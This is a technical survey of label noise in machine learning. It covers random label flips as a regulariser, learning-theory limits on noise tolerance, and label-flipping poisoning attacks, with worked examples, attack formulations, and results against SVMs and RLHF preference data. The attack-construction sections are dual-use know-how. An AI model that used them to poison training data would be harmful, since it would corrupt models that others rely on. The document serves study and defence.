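# Deliberate label noise as a regulariser and as data poisoning

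## What flipping a label does to training

Label noise is incorrect labels in a machine-learning model's training data, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat or "honest" on a fraudulent payment. Much of it is accidental and comes from annotation errors or limited expertise, but some is deliberate. Engineers flip labels at random because this can improve the model's performance on new data, while attackers flip a chosen few because this can make the model fail.

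Supervised learning fits a model's adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ, to a training set of examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as the pixels of an image, with a label y, such as the name of what the image shows. A loss function measures how badly the model's output fits a label, and training adjusts the parameters to minimise the average loss over the training set. The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient consists of the loss's slope with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples for each step, which takes much less computation on large data sets. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

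A model has to work on examples it wasn't trained on, so a low training loss is not enough. Large neural networks have enough parameters to reach a low loss by memorising incidental details of the training set, such as a smudge that happens to appear in three pictures of cats. This is called overfitting, and a regulariser is anything added to training that discourages it. Penalties on large parameters are a familiar regulariser, and label noise is a less obvious one.

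Data poisoning means corrupting training data to harm or steer the trained model. NIST, the US standards institute, includes it in a taxonomy of the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning. In a label-flipping attack, the poisoner can change labels but not inputs. This restriction is tight but realistic. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the example of workers hired to label a fixed set of images from a fixed list of classes, where a dishonest worker can corrupt the data only by choosing wrong labels.

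### Random or chosen, fresh or fixed, many or few

Whether wrong labels help or hurt depends first on how they are selected. Random flips are made without regard to their effect. The standard form is symmetric noise, which replaces a label with any other class with equal probability, whatever the input. Chosen flips are wrong labels that an attacker selects for their effect on the model. An individual random flip differs from a chosen one only in how it was selected. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) makes the same distinction for human preference data, between annotators' errors and flips placed to move a model towards an attacker's target.

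The effect of label noise also depends on when it is drawn. Fresh noise is redrawn at every training step, so any given label is right most of the time. Fixed noise is set once before training, so the same labels stay wrong throughout. Engineers who inject noise as a regulariser can use fresh noise because they control the training loop, but an attacker who tampers with a stored data set can only leave fixed errors.

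The number of flipped labels alone is a poor guide to their effect. In the example below, flipping a quarter of the labels can do no harm or can make half the predictions wrong.

### The gradient shift

Logistic regression is the simplest model in which to see what one flip does. Labels are +1 or −1. The model computes a weighted sum of the input's features, θ·x, and predicts its sign. The product y θ·x is the margin: it is positive when the prediction matches the label, and larger when the model is more confident. The logistic loss is

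ℓ(x, y; θ) = log(1 + exp(−y θ·x)).

Let σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), a function that turns any number into a probability. The gradient of the loss on the example (x, y) is then

−σ(−y θ·x) y x.

Put −y in place of y, and the gradient on the flipped example is

σ(y θ·x) y x.

Subtract the original gradient from the flipped one:

σ(y θ·x) y x + σ(−y θ·x) y x = y x,

because σ(a) + σ(−a) = 1 for every a. The parameters have dropped out. Flipping the label of (x, y) changes its gradient by exactly yx, at the start of training, at the end, and everywhere between. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, a paper on finding the training examples that most affect a model, derive this identity on the way to estimating what a flip does to the fitted parameters. The change yx is the example's gradient shift.

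Flipping a label adds the example's margin, m, to the logistic loss, because log(1 + exp(m)) exceeds log(1 + exp(−m)) by exactly m. This added term penalises confidence in the true label in proportion to the margin.

If each label flips independently with probability p, the total shift averages p times the sum of yx over the data. That sum measures how strongly each feature goes with the label, so the average shift reduces the weights on informative features. This is why random flips act as a regulariser and, on average, amount to training on softened labels. The actual shift varies around this average depending on which labels flip, but shifts in opposite directions mostly cancel, so the variation grows only as the square root of the number of flips.

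An attacker can avoid this cancelling by flipping only the labels of examples whose shifts point the same way, since every shift yx can be computed from the data before training begins. The total shift then grows in proportion to the number of flips. On 1,000 examples, it is roughly ten times what random flips would typically produce, and the ratio grows with the size of the dataset. If 100,000 of a million balanced labels are flipped at random, the typical fluctuation along a feature of size 1 is 300, whereas the same number of flips that all line up produces a total shift of 100,000.

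How far a given shift moves the fitted model depends on the curvature of the loss around the solution. The same shift moves the parameters much further where the loss is nearly flat than where it curves steeply. Bhatt and colleagues approximate the movement as −H⁻¹yx/n for one flip among n examples, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. This estimate is linear, so it suits small changes rather than wholesale relabelling.

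The identity also extends to linear models with several classes, where changing a label from class a to class b adds x to the gradient for a's weights and subtracts x from the gradient for b's, whatever the parameters. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a counterpart for labels that record which of two responses a judge preferred. In a neural network, however, the shift depends on the parameters. If the network's output is f(x; θ), flipping a binary label y shifts the loss gradient by y times the gradient of f. That gradient changes as the network learns, so an attacker's calculations made before training are only a guide.

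### A thousand points

An example training set has 1,000 points with two features, each +1 or −1, and 250 points for each of the four combinations. The label equals the first feature. The second feature is irrelevant, since it agrees with the label on 500 points and disagrees on the other 500.

The shift yx for any point is +1 along the first feature. Along the second, it is +1 if that feature agrees with the label and −1 if it disagrees. Flipping 100 labels at random gives a total shift of exactly 100 along the first feature. The total along the second is the sum of 100 draws from a balanced pool of +1s and −1s, so the total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 900/999), or about 9.5. If an attacker instead flips 100 labels only at points where the second feature agrees with the label, the total along the second feature is 100.

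To see what this does to predictions, fit a logistic model with one weight for each feature, w₁ and w₂, and no constant term. On the 500 agreeing points the margin, measured against the true label, is always w₁ + w₂. On the 500 disagreeing points it is always w₁ − w₂. Two weights can set these two margins separately, so each group settles its own. If k of a group's 500 labels are wrong, the group's loss at margin m is

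(500 − k) log(1 + exp(−m)) + k log(1 + exp(m)),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

m = ln((500 − k)/k).

This margin is the log-odds of a correct label in the group. If fewer than half the group's labels are wrong, the margin is positive and the model classifies the whole group correctly. If no labels are wrong (k = 0), no finite margin is optimal, and the margin keeps growing for as long as training lasts.

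| Flips | Wrong labels, agreeing group | Wrong labels, disagreeing group | Margin, agreeing group | Margin, disagreeing group | Points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random (even split) | 50 | 50 | ln(450/50) = 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| 100 chosen | 100 | 0 | ln(400/100) = 1.39 | grows without limit | 0 |
| 251 random (nearly even split) | 125 | 126 | ln(375/125) = 1.10 | ln(374/126) = 1.09 | 0 |
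| 251 chosen | 251 | 0 | ln(249/251) = −0.008 | grows without limit | 500 |

When the 100 random flips split evenly, training gives w₁ = 2.20 and w₂ = 0, so the irrelevant feature doesn't affect the model's predictions. The gradient shift gives the same value of w₁. When w₂ is zero, the true labels contribute −1,000σ(−w₁) to the summed gradient along the first feature, and the flips add 100. The two cancel when σ(−w₁) = 0.1, which gives w₁ = ln 9 = 2.20. On clean data w₁ would have grown without limit, so the flips cap the model's confidence at 90%, the share of labels that are correct. A typical uneven split, 55 against 45, moves w₂ only to about −0.11.

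The 100 chosen flips distort the weights badly but cause no errors. The disagreeing group has no wrong labels, so its margin rises throughout training while the agreeing group's stays at 1.39. If training stops when the disagreeing group's margin reaches 6, the weights are about 3.7 and −2.3, and the model relies heavily on a feature that carries no information. It still classifies every point correctly because correct labels outnumber wrong ones 400 to 100 in the agreeing group, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the distortion.

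Random and chosen flips start to produce different results at 251 flips. Random flips put about 125 wrong labels in each group, and the split would have to be some 18 standard deviations from even for either group to lose its correct majority. The model therefore classifies all 1,000 points correctly, although a quarter of its training labels are wrong. The chosen flips all fall in the agreeing group, leaving it with 249 correct labels and 251 wrong ones. The group's margin drops just below zero, and the model misclassifies all 500 of its points while still classifying the other 500 correctly.

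So the attacker needs a majority only within a group that the model can tell apart from the rest. Here that group is half the data. If another feature singled out 20 otherwise identical points, 11 wrong labels among them would be enough to flip the model's predictions for all 20. The data here are also symmetric by construction, so random flips on average affect only the weight on the first feature. In asymmetric data, they can also tilt the model's decision boundary.

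The same gap between chosen and random flips appears with real images, though it is less stark. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At each epoch, their simulated attacker ranked the labels it could change by how far flipping each one would turn the overall gradient away from the direction it would have without the attack, then flipped the highest-ranked. This generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. For an equal number of flips, the attacker often did more harm by choosing from a larger pool of labels than by flipping a larger share of a small one, as one would expect if the damage comes from finding shifts in the gradient that point the same way. But this attacker reads the model's parameters and chooses again every epoch, which someone who tampers once with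 a stored data set cannot do.

### Why fresh noise averages out

If each of the 1,000 points has its label flipped with probability 0.1, the total shift along the irrelevant second feature has a standard deviation of about 9.5. With fixed noise, the same shift recurs at every step, so a shift of 9.5 adds up to 95,000 after 10,000 steps. With fresh noise, the shift at each step is independent of the others, and the sum after 10,000 steps is typically 950, an average of less than 0.1 a step. The average push along the first feature remains in both cases, but fresh noise removes the lasting preference for one accidental direction. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that the step-by-step jitter still moves training among solutions that fit the data equally well.

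The contrast is sharper for a model large enough to memorise single examples. Suppose it can raise the margin m of one example without affecting the others. A step with the true label pushes m up in proportion to σ(−m), and a step with the flipped label pushes it down in proportion to σ(m). As the model grows more confident, the upward pushes shrink and the rare downward ones grow. The margin settles on the correct side, around the value where they balance, m = ln((1 − p)/p), which is again 2.20 for a flip rate p of 0.1. If the wrong label is fixed, no step corrects it, and the model can keep growing more confident in the error.

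Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, proved that fresh flips can restrain memorisation in this way. In their setting, each input has a faint signal that reveals the label and a stronger patch of random noise. Ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero by memorising the noise patches, but its error on new data stays at 24% or more. When a small share of labels is flipped afresh at every step, memorisation levels off while the weight on the signal keeps growing. The training loss never approaches zero, but the error on new data becomes vanishingly small when the inputs have enough dimensions. In a simulation with 200 training examples, 2,000 dimensions and a flip rate of 10%, the training loss hovered around 0.5 as test accuracy climbed, as the theory predicts. The proof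 covers a two-layer network on idealised data whose stored labels are all correct, and leaves open how much the mechanism matters in a large network on real data.

Fixed noise has the opposite effect on a flexible model. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small neural network on MNIST after replacing 20% of the labels, once, with random wrong digits. After five epochs the network gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images, and its accuracy on new images peaked at 97.3% around epoch 6. It then memorised the errors, reproducing half of the wrong labels by epoch 18 and 98% by epoch 200. By then its accuracy on new images had fallen to 85.5%, compared with 98.5% for a network trained on clean labels. With 40% of labels wrong, accuracy peaked at 96.5% but ended at 65.9%.

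These flips were random, and symmetric noise at a similar density did not harm the two-weight model above because that model has no spare parameters to fit individual errors. The network has plenty, so even random flips can harm it if they stay fixed and training runs long enough.

The use of wrong labels as a regulariser and their use as an attack have largely separate histories. In 1985, learning theorists began to ask how many wrong labels a learner can tolerate, and from 2015 engineers deliberately injected noise into deep networks. Work on attackers who choose which labels to flip started in 2011, and the first proved limits on the damage they can do followed in 2017. Researchers combined the two lines of work in 2020, when they used random flips to provide a guarantee against flips chosen by an attacker.

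## How many wrong labels a learner can bear, 1985 to 2010

Early learning theorists found that the share of wrong labels a learner can tolerate depends on how the errors arise. If labels flip independently at random, a learner with enough examples can succeed at any flip rate below one half. If an adversary controls some of the examples, their share must stay below roughly the error rate allowed in the learner's predictions.

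Both results use Leslie Valiant's 1984 criterion of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An unknown rule labels inputs as positive or negative, and the learner receives random labelled examples from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a rule that mislabels less than a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate this with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers on sight after a training period with thorough searches of every traveller's luggage. If the official must judge 80% of travellers correctly, and the customs service wants 98% confidence that training succeeds, then ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

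Suppose the official has N candidate rules, one of them correct. With perfect labels, (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples are enough, and the official can pick any rule that fits them all. A rule with an error above ε fits m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, so a bad rule is unlikely to fit every example. For 1,000 candidate rules, 55 travellers are enough. But a single wrong label can make this method fail, because the correct rule then no longer fits every example, and perhaps no rule does.

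### Fewest disagreements

In Angluin and Laird's model, each label flips independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. This is symmetric noise with two classes, and theorists call it random classification noise. Angluin and Laird handle it by picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples.

To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong on a share r of inputs. It disagrees with an example if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

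r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = η + r(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has r = 0 and disagrees at rate η. Any rule with an error of ε or more disagrees at a rate of at least η + ε(1 − 2η). Noise raises every rule's count of disagreements and narrows the gap between good and bad rules, but it doesn't change their order. The learner only needs enough examples to measure a gap of ε(1 − 2η) reliably, and a standard bound on sampling error gives

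m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²).

Noise multiplies the number of examples in the bound by 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.56 at η = 0.1 and 25 at η = 0.4. The customs official with 1,000 candidate rules would need about 900 travellers at a noise rate of 10% and about 14,400 at 40%. Without noise the same formula gives 576, far more than the 55 above, because it grows with 1/ε² while the noise-free bound grows with 1/ε. Laird removed that excess in 1987. The dependence on the noise rate is harder to remove. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)² as η approaches one half.

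The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate η in advance. The correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate η and every other rule disagrees at a higher rate, so the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample estimates η.

The argument depends on the noise being even across inputs. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are both truly positive. Input *a* makes up 10% of the data and its label is wrong 60% of the time, while *b* makes up 90% and its label is wrong 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of labels, but a rule that classifies *a* as negative and *b* as positive disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore misclassifies *a*, even though fewer than half of all the labels are wrong.

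Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-complete even for rules as simple as "positive if all of these features are present", so no efficient method is known and none exists unless P = NP. They found an efficient alternative for some families of rules, such as lists of conditions that a positive input must all satisfy. An input that violates a genuine condition is truly negative, so it is labelled positive only by mistake, at rate η. An input that violates a spurious condition is labelled positive more often. The learner can therefore test each condition separately and keep those with the lowest rates of positive labels among the inputs that violate them, without searching every combination.

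### Two worlds that look the same

In 1985, Valiant considered a much harsher kind of noise, called malicious noise. With probability β, an adversary replaces an example with any input and label it likes. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of inputs and the state of the learning algorithm. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) proved that once β reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee an error below ε, regardless of how many examples or how much computing power it has.

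Their proof constructs two worlds, A and B, that produce the same data but require different answers. If ε = 0.1, the limit is 1/11, or 9.1%. Of the four inputs, v is positive in both worlds, x is negative in both, u is positive only in A, and w is positive only in B. The learner draws 1,100 positive and 1,100 negative examples, and the adversary replaces 100 of each.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
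| Genuine positive examples | 100 u, 900 v | 100 w, 900 v |
| Planted positive examples | 100 w | 100 u |
| Genuine negative examples | 100 w, 900 x | 100 u, 900 x |
| Planted negative examples | 100 u | 100 w |

In both worlds the learner sees 100 u, 900 v and 100 w with positive labels, and 100 u, 100 w and 900 x with negative labels. It must still classify u, and it will be wrong on 10% of the genuine negatives in world B if it chooses positive, or on 10% of the genuine positives in world A if it chooses negative. Real samples would fluctuate around these counts, but the fluctuations follow the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can't use them to tell the worlds apart.

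In general, the planted examples match the genuine ones when β = (1 − β)ε, which gives β = ε/(1 + ε). An adversary with a larger share can leave some of its examples untouched and have the same effect. Researchers later used a similar argument to find the limits of certified defences.

Learning is possible below the limit but can require many examples. Kearns and Li showed that choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements succeeds when β is below ε/4, given enough examples. This strategy becomes inefficient close to the limit. When β is a small margin Δ below ε/(1 + ε), it needs at least on the order of dε/Δ² examples, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of rules can label in every possible way.

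### An adversary who can change only labels

The adversary in the table plants inputs as well as labels, so u and w appear about twice as often as they naturally would. An attacker who can only flip labels can't change how often inputs appear, and how much of the ε/(1 + ε) limit still holds depends on who chooses which labels can be attacked.

Suppose each label comes under the attacker's control at random, with probability β, and the attacker may flip it or leave it. Then at most about a fraction β of the labels in any group of inputs can be wrong. If β is below one half, correct labels remain the majority in every group, and a rule with error ε disagrees with the labels more often than the correct rule does, by at least ε(1 − 2β). Picking the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore works again, and the limit on β rises to one half.

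An attacker who can choose which labels to flip is much more dangerous. If two rules differ only on one group of indistinguishable inputs, which makes up a share ε of the data, the attacker can flip half the labels in that group, or ε/2 of all the labels. The group's labels are then evenly split whichever rule is correct, and a learner that picks the wrong rule has an error of ε. Flipping 5% of labels can therefore cause an error of 10%, compared with 9.1% under malicious noise. The 251 chosen flips in the thousand-point example worked the same way, by outnumbering the correct labels in one group. Theorists use the term nasty noise for an adversary who selects which examples to corrupt, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares this model with Valiant's.

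Kearns and Li proved that the ε/(1 + ε) bound also applies to random label noise if the learner sees only positive examples. Such a learner can't check whether an input that sometimes appears as a positive appears far more often as a negative.

### Learning from averages

By the early 1990s theorists had efficient noise-tolerant algorithms for a few families of rules, each with its own proof. Kearns (1998) gave a general explanation in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*. In his model the learner makes statistical queries, such as "how often does this feature agree with the label?", instead of seeing individual examples. The answers are accurate to within a stated tolerance. He proved that any family of rules that can be learned efficiently this way can also be learned efficiently under random classification noise, at any noise rate below one half.

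The proof works by undoing the noise. Suppose a feature agrees with the true label with probability P. If labels flip with probability η, it agrees with the noisy label with probability

Q = (1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = η + (1 − 2η)P,

so P = (Q − η)/(1 − 2η). If a feature agrees with 74% of noisy labels at a flip rate of 10%, it agrees with (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 80% of the true ones. Some queries depend on the label for only part of the inputs, and Kearns's full formula handles the two parts separately. Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies any error in the estimate of Q. To compensate, the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, the same factor as for fewest disagreements.

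Kearns found that almost every family of rules then known to be efficiently learnable is learnable from statistical queries. The notable exception was parity, where the label records whether an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. Each clean example gives an exact equation about the subset, and a learner can find the subset by solving the equations together. But a single wrong equation can make the solution wrong, and averages don't help because no small set of bits is correlated with the label. Kearns proved that no learner can learn parity efficiently from statistical queries, and he knew of no efficient way to learn it from noisy labels.

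### Random noise can defeat a convex loss

Minimising the number of disagreements is often too slow, so practical methods usually minimise a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, instead. They can lose their tolerance of random flips as a result. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this for a large class of boosting algorithms, which combine many weak classifiers into one weighted vote. For any convex loss in their class and any flip rate between 0 and one half, they constructed a data set that the algorithm learns perfectly from clean labels but gets half wrong when labels are randomly flipped at that rate.

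The data set has four examples with two features each, all with the true label +1. One example is (1, 0), one is (γ, 5γ), and two are (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. A classifier that gives all the weight to the first feature labels all four correctly.

Suppose the learner minimises the logistic loss, with a flip rate of 0.1, γ = 0.02 and unlimited data, so that each example carries its true label exactly 90% of the time. With weights w₁ and w₂, the margins are w₁ for (1, 0), 0.02(w₁ + 5w₂) for (γ, 5γ), and 0.02(w₁ − w₂) for the two copies. Taken alone, each example would have the lowest loss at a margin of ln 9 = 2.20. The example (1, 0) keeps w₁ close to 2.20, because above that value its flipped copies add more loss than its correct copies remove. If w₂ is zero, the other three examples then have margins of about 0.04, far below 2.20.

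Raising w₂ can then reduce the total loss, because it raises the margin of (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it lowers the margin of each copy of (γ, −γ). The total loss is lowest at about w₁ = 2.45 and w₂ = 9.3, where the two copies each have a margin of −0.14. The model misclassifies both, although correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one on every input.

Long and Servedio showed that neither stopping early nor setting a limit on the total weight in advance prevents the failure. They also ran three boosting algorithms on 100 data sets built on the same pattern, with 10% label noise. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, the best-known method, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss penalises large negative margins less severely. Another type of booster, which sorts examples into separate bins as it trains, provably tolerates random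 flips and would classify all four examples correctly at any noise rate below one quarter.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the linear model, not the convex loss, causes the failure. The arithmetic above supports them. The thousand-point example had two weights for two groups, but here there are two weights for three distinct inputs, so raising the margin on one input lowers it on another. A model that could set all three margins separately would put each at 2.20 and make no mistakes. Long and Servedio had themselves noted that choosing the function freely would avoid the problem. But when the noise is fixed, that freedom also lets the model memorise the wrong labels.

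### Noise added on purpose

All these theorists treated noise as a problem that learners had to tolerate, but neural-network researchers started to add it deliberately, at first mostly to inputs. In *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise*, Koistinen and Holmström (1991) studied networks trained on artificial examples made by adding noise to the original ones. In *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) explained why this can help. With a squared-error loss, a little input noise of variance s² has the same effect as adding a penalty of s² times the squared slope of the network's output with respect to its inputs. The noise therefore discourages functions that change sharply between nearby inputs.

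Noise in the targets, the values that the network has to reproduce, doesn't create any such penalty. Let f be the network's output, t the target, and ν random noise with mean zero and variance s². The average loss over the noise is

E[(f − t − ν)²] = (f − t)² − 2(f − t)E[ν] + E[ν²] = (f − t)² + s².

The middle term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and the constant s² doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the same parameters minimise the average objective with or without the noise. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, also concluded that target noise has practically no effect on generalisation, whereas input noise and weight noise can improve it.

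This conclusion is narrower than it looks. The average objective stays the same, but each training step still receives a random push of −2ν times the gradient of f, and this jitter can move training among equally good solutions. Flipped labels also don't have mean zero. If y is +1 or −1 and flips with probability p, the average label is (1 − 2p)y, and the average squared loss is

(f − (1 − 2p)y)² + 4p(1 − p).

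A flip rate of 0.1 is equivalent to training towards average labels of 0.8 and −0.8 instead of 1 and −1. If the model is flexible enough to reach these averages, its outputs shrink but keep their signs.

### Votes over trees trained on wrong labels

The main early successes with deliberate label noise came from ensembles, sets of models that vote on each prediction. The standard method was bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data. Breiman (2000), in *Randomizing Outputs to Increase Prediction Accuracy*, asked whether randomising the labels alone was enough.

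He trained 100 decision trees on the same inputs, with a new set of random label flips for each tree. A flipped label became another class with a probability proportional to how common that class was, so the mix of classes stayed about the same. In a variant he called output smearing, he coded each class as a column of zeros and ones and added Gaussian noise to the columns.

The noise made individual trees less accurate but improved their combined vote. On an artificial two-class problem, a tree trained on the original labels misclassified an average of 23.1% of new points. Flipping a quarter of the labels raised that average to 33.1%, but a vote of 100 trees trained this way misclassified only 5.4%, because the trees made different mistakes and most of them cancelled out. The noise is fixed while a tree is trained but redrawn for each new tree, much as fresh noise is drawn at each training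 step.

Flipping had a lower error than bagging on 14 of 15 data sets. On a set of handwritten digits its error was 8.9%, compared with 10.5% for bagging and 16.5% for a single tree. On letter recognition it was 4.7%, compared with 6.4% and 13.2%. The best flip rates ranged from 15% to 50%. These figures somewhat overstate flipping's accuracy, because Breiman tried nine flip rates on each data set and reported the lowest error. Smearing did about as well without such tuning. AdaBoost's error rate averaged 5% below that of smearing.

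Breiman's scheme kept the mix of classes constant, which caused a problem when one class was rare. Examples of the rare class whose labels flipped to the common class could outnumber those that kept their correct label. *Switching Class Labels to Generate Classification Ensembles* (Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez, 2005) instead used symmetric noise, switching the labels of a fixed share p of the examples, picked at random. With K classes, the correct label remains the most common one on average as long as p is below (K − 1)/K. The two schemes were compared on a breast-cancer data set in which 34% of cases belonged to the smaller class. At a flip rate of 40%, Breiman's scheme had an error of 34.4%, because it assigned nearly everything to the larger class, while symmetric noise gave an error of 3.0%.

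Martínez-Muñoz and Suárez grew each tree until it fitted the switched labels perfectly, so each tree was wrong on a share p of the original training labels, independently of the others. With two classes, the vote is wrong on a training example when more than half the trees are wrong on it, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. At p = 0.4, the training error is about 25% for 11 trees, 2% for 101 and less than one in a billion for 1,001. High switching rates therefore need large ensembles, and they used 1,000 trees where Breiman had used 100.

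The test errors below come from their experiments with a switching rate of three fifths of the maximum, which did best overall.

| Data set | Classes | Labels switched | Single tree | Bagging | Boosting | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 11 | 55% | 26.5% | 13.2% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| Waveform | 3 | 40% | 29.0% | 19.4% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 30% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
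| Diabetes | 2 | 30% | 27.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.6% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | 30% | 17.3% | 8.9% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

At this rate, switching had a lower error than bagging on 12 of 15 data sets and a lower error than boosting on 10. On the vowel data, switching had less than half the error of bagging, even though most of the labels given to each tree were wrong. This was possible because the wrong labels were spread over ten other classes and differed from tree to tree. No single original label has much influence on the trees' combined vote, and the 2020 guarantee against deliberately chosen label flips relies on this property.

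## Attackers choose which labels to flip, 2011 to the present

Kearns and Li proved how much damage an adversary could do in principle, but didn't show which labels to flip in a given data set. Security researchers took up that question in 2011. Spam filters often learn from labels that outsiders supply, so someone who keeps reporting legitimate mail as spam can teach a filter to block it. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) showed that an attacker who controls some training labels can subvert a support vector machine, one of the most popular classifiers of the time.

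Work on such attacks starts from a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Many studies assume a worst-case attacker. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, give the attacker the training data, the learning algorithm and its loss function, plus a separate set of correctly labelled examples for measuring the damage. They call this unrealistic, but a system that withstands such an attacker will also withstand one who knows less. The threat model also limits the number of flips, and it can count some flips more heavily towards that limit if they are easier to notice. The attacker may want to cause as many errors as possible or one particular error, such as classifying trucks as deer.

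### Two nested optimisations

The attacker must commit to the flips before training starts, and so has to predict how the learner will respond. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise, so that the label becomes yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ). The attacker's problem is then to choose z so as to

maximise Σ ℓ(x, y; θ(z)) over a set T of correctly labelled test examples, subject to Σ cᵢzᵢ ≤ C,

where θ(z) is the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ); θ) + R(θ) over the training set.

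Here cᵢ is the cost of flipping label i, C is the budget and R is the learner's penalty on complicated models. This is called a bilevel problem because the learner's optimisation sits inside the attacker's. An attacker who wants the model to make one particular mistake replaces the sum over T with a measure of how often the model makes it.

Choosing the best labels to flip is hard because the only sure way to evaluate a set of flips is to train on it, and there are too many sets to try them all. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 labels by checking all 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. They stopped the program after it had run for a month on a 12-core workstation.

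The effect of one flip also depends on which other labels are flipped. In the thousand-point example, flipping 249 labels in the agreeing group changes no predictions, but flipping 251 makes the model wrong on 500 points. An attacker who tested flips one at a time and counted errors would find no difference between them. Attackers therefore usually maximise the loss, which starts to rise before any prediction changes.

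Paudice and colleagues use a greedy method that tries every remaining flip, retraining the model each time, then keeps the flip that raises the loss most and repeats. Choosing 20 flips among 100 labels this way takes 1,810 training runs, compared with about 5 × 10²⁰ for an exhaustive search. But the method can miss flips that look useless alone and may be valuable in combination with others.

For logistic regression, an attacker can use the gradient shift to estimate the effect of a flip without retraining. If g is the gradient of the attacker's objective, flipping the label of (x, y) changes that objective by about −g·H⁻¹yx/n, where H is again the Hessian of the average loss. The attacker can calculate this number for every example and flip the labels with the highest values. The estimate becomes less reliable as flips accumulate.

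All these approximations find damaging flips but do not rule out worse ones, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Upper bounds on the damage, for defences that remove outliers, first appeared in 2017.

### Support vector machines under attack

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. Some points may fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, with a penalty given by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where y is the point's label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the machine's score for x. A linear kernel gives a flat boundary, while a radial basis function (RBF) kernel lets the boundary curve around small clusters of points.

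Xiao and colleagues replace the nested problem with an easier one. They look for a relabelled training set that the original SVM fits badly but a retrained SVM would fit well, since the retrained SVM must then differ greatly from the original. To make the search tractable, they allow fractional flips between 0 and 1. Their algorithm alternates between fitting an SVM to the current flips and choosing the best flips for that SVM. It usually converges within 5 to 10 rounds, then turns the largest fractions into whole flips. This takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

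They first tested the attack on two artificial patterns with 100 training points each, flipping 20 labels. The RBF machine's error on new points rose from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other. Flipping 20 labels at random hardly changed the error.

They then trained on 200 examples from each of ten real data sets and measured how many flips it took to raise the error to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The table gives the share of training labels flipped at that point for five of the sets, averaged over 60 repetitions.

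| Data set | RBF, random flips | RBF, chosen flips | Linear, random flips | Linear, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 31.0% | 10.9% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| a9a | 31.5% | 12.0% | 43.7% | 29.8% |
| gisette | 38.7% | 17.8% | 47.0% | 37.9% |
| satimage | 41.8% | 22.3% | 45.4% | 25.5% |
| dna | 40.9% | 17.0% | 42.5% | 44.2% |

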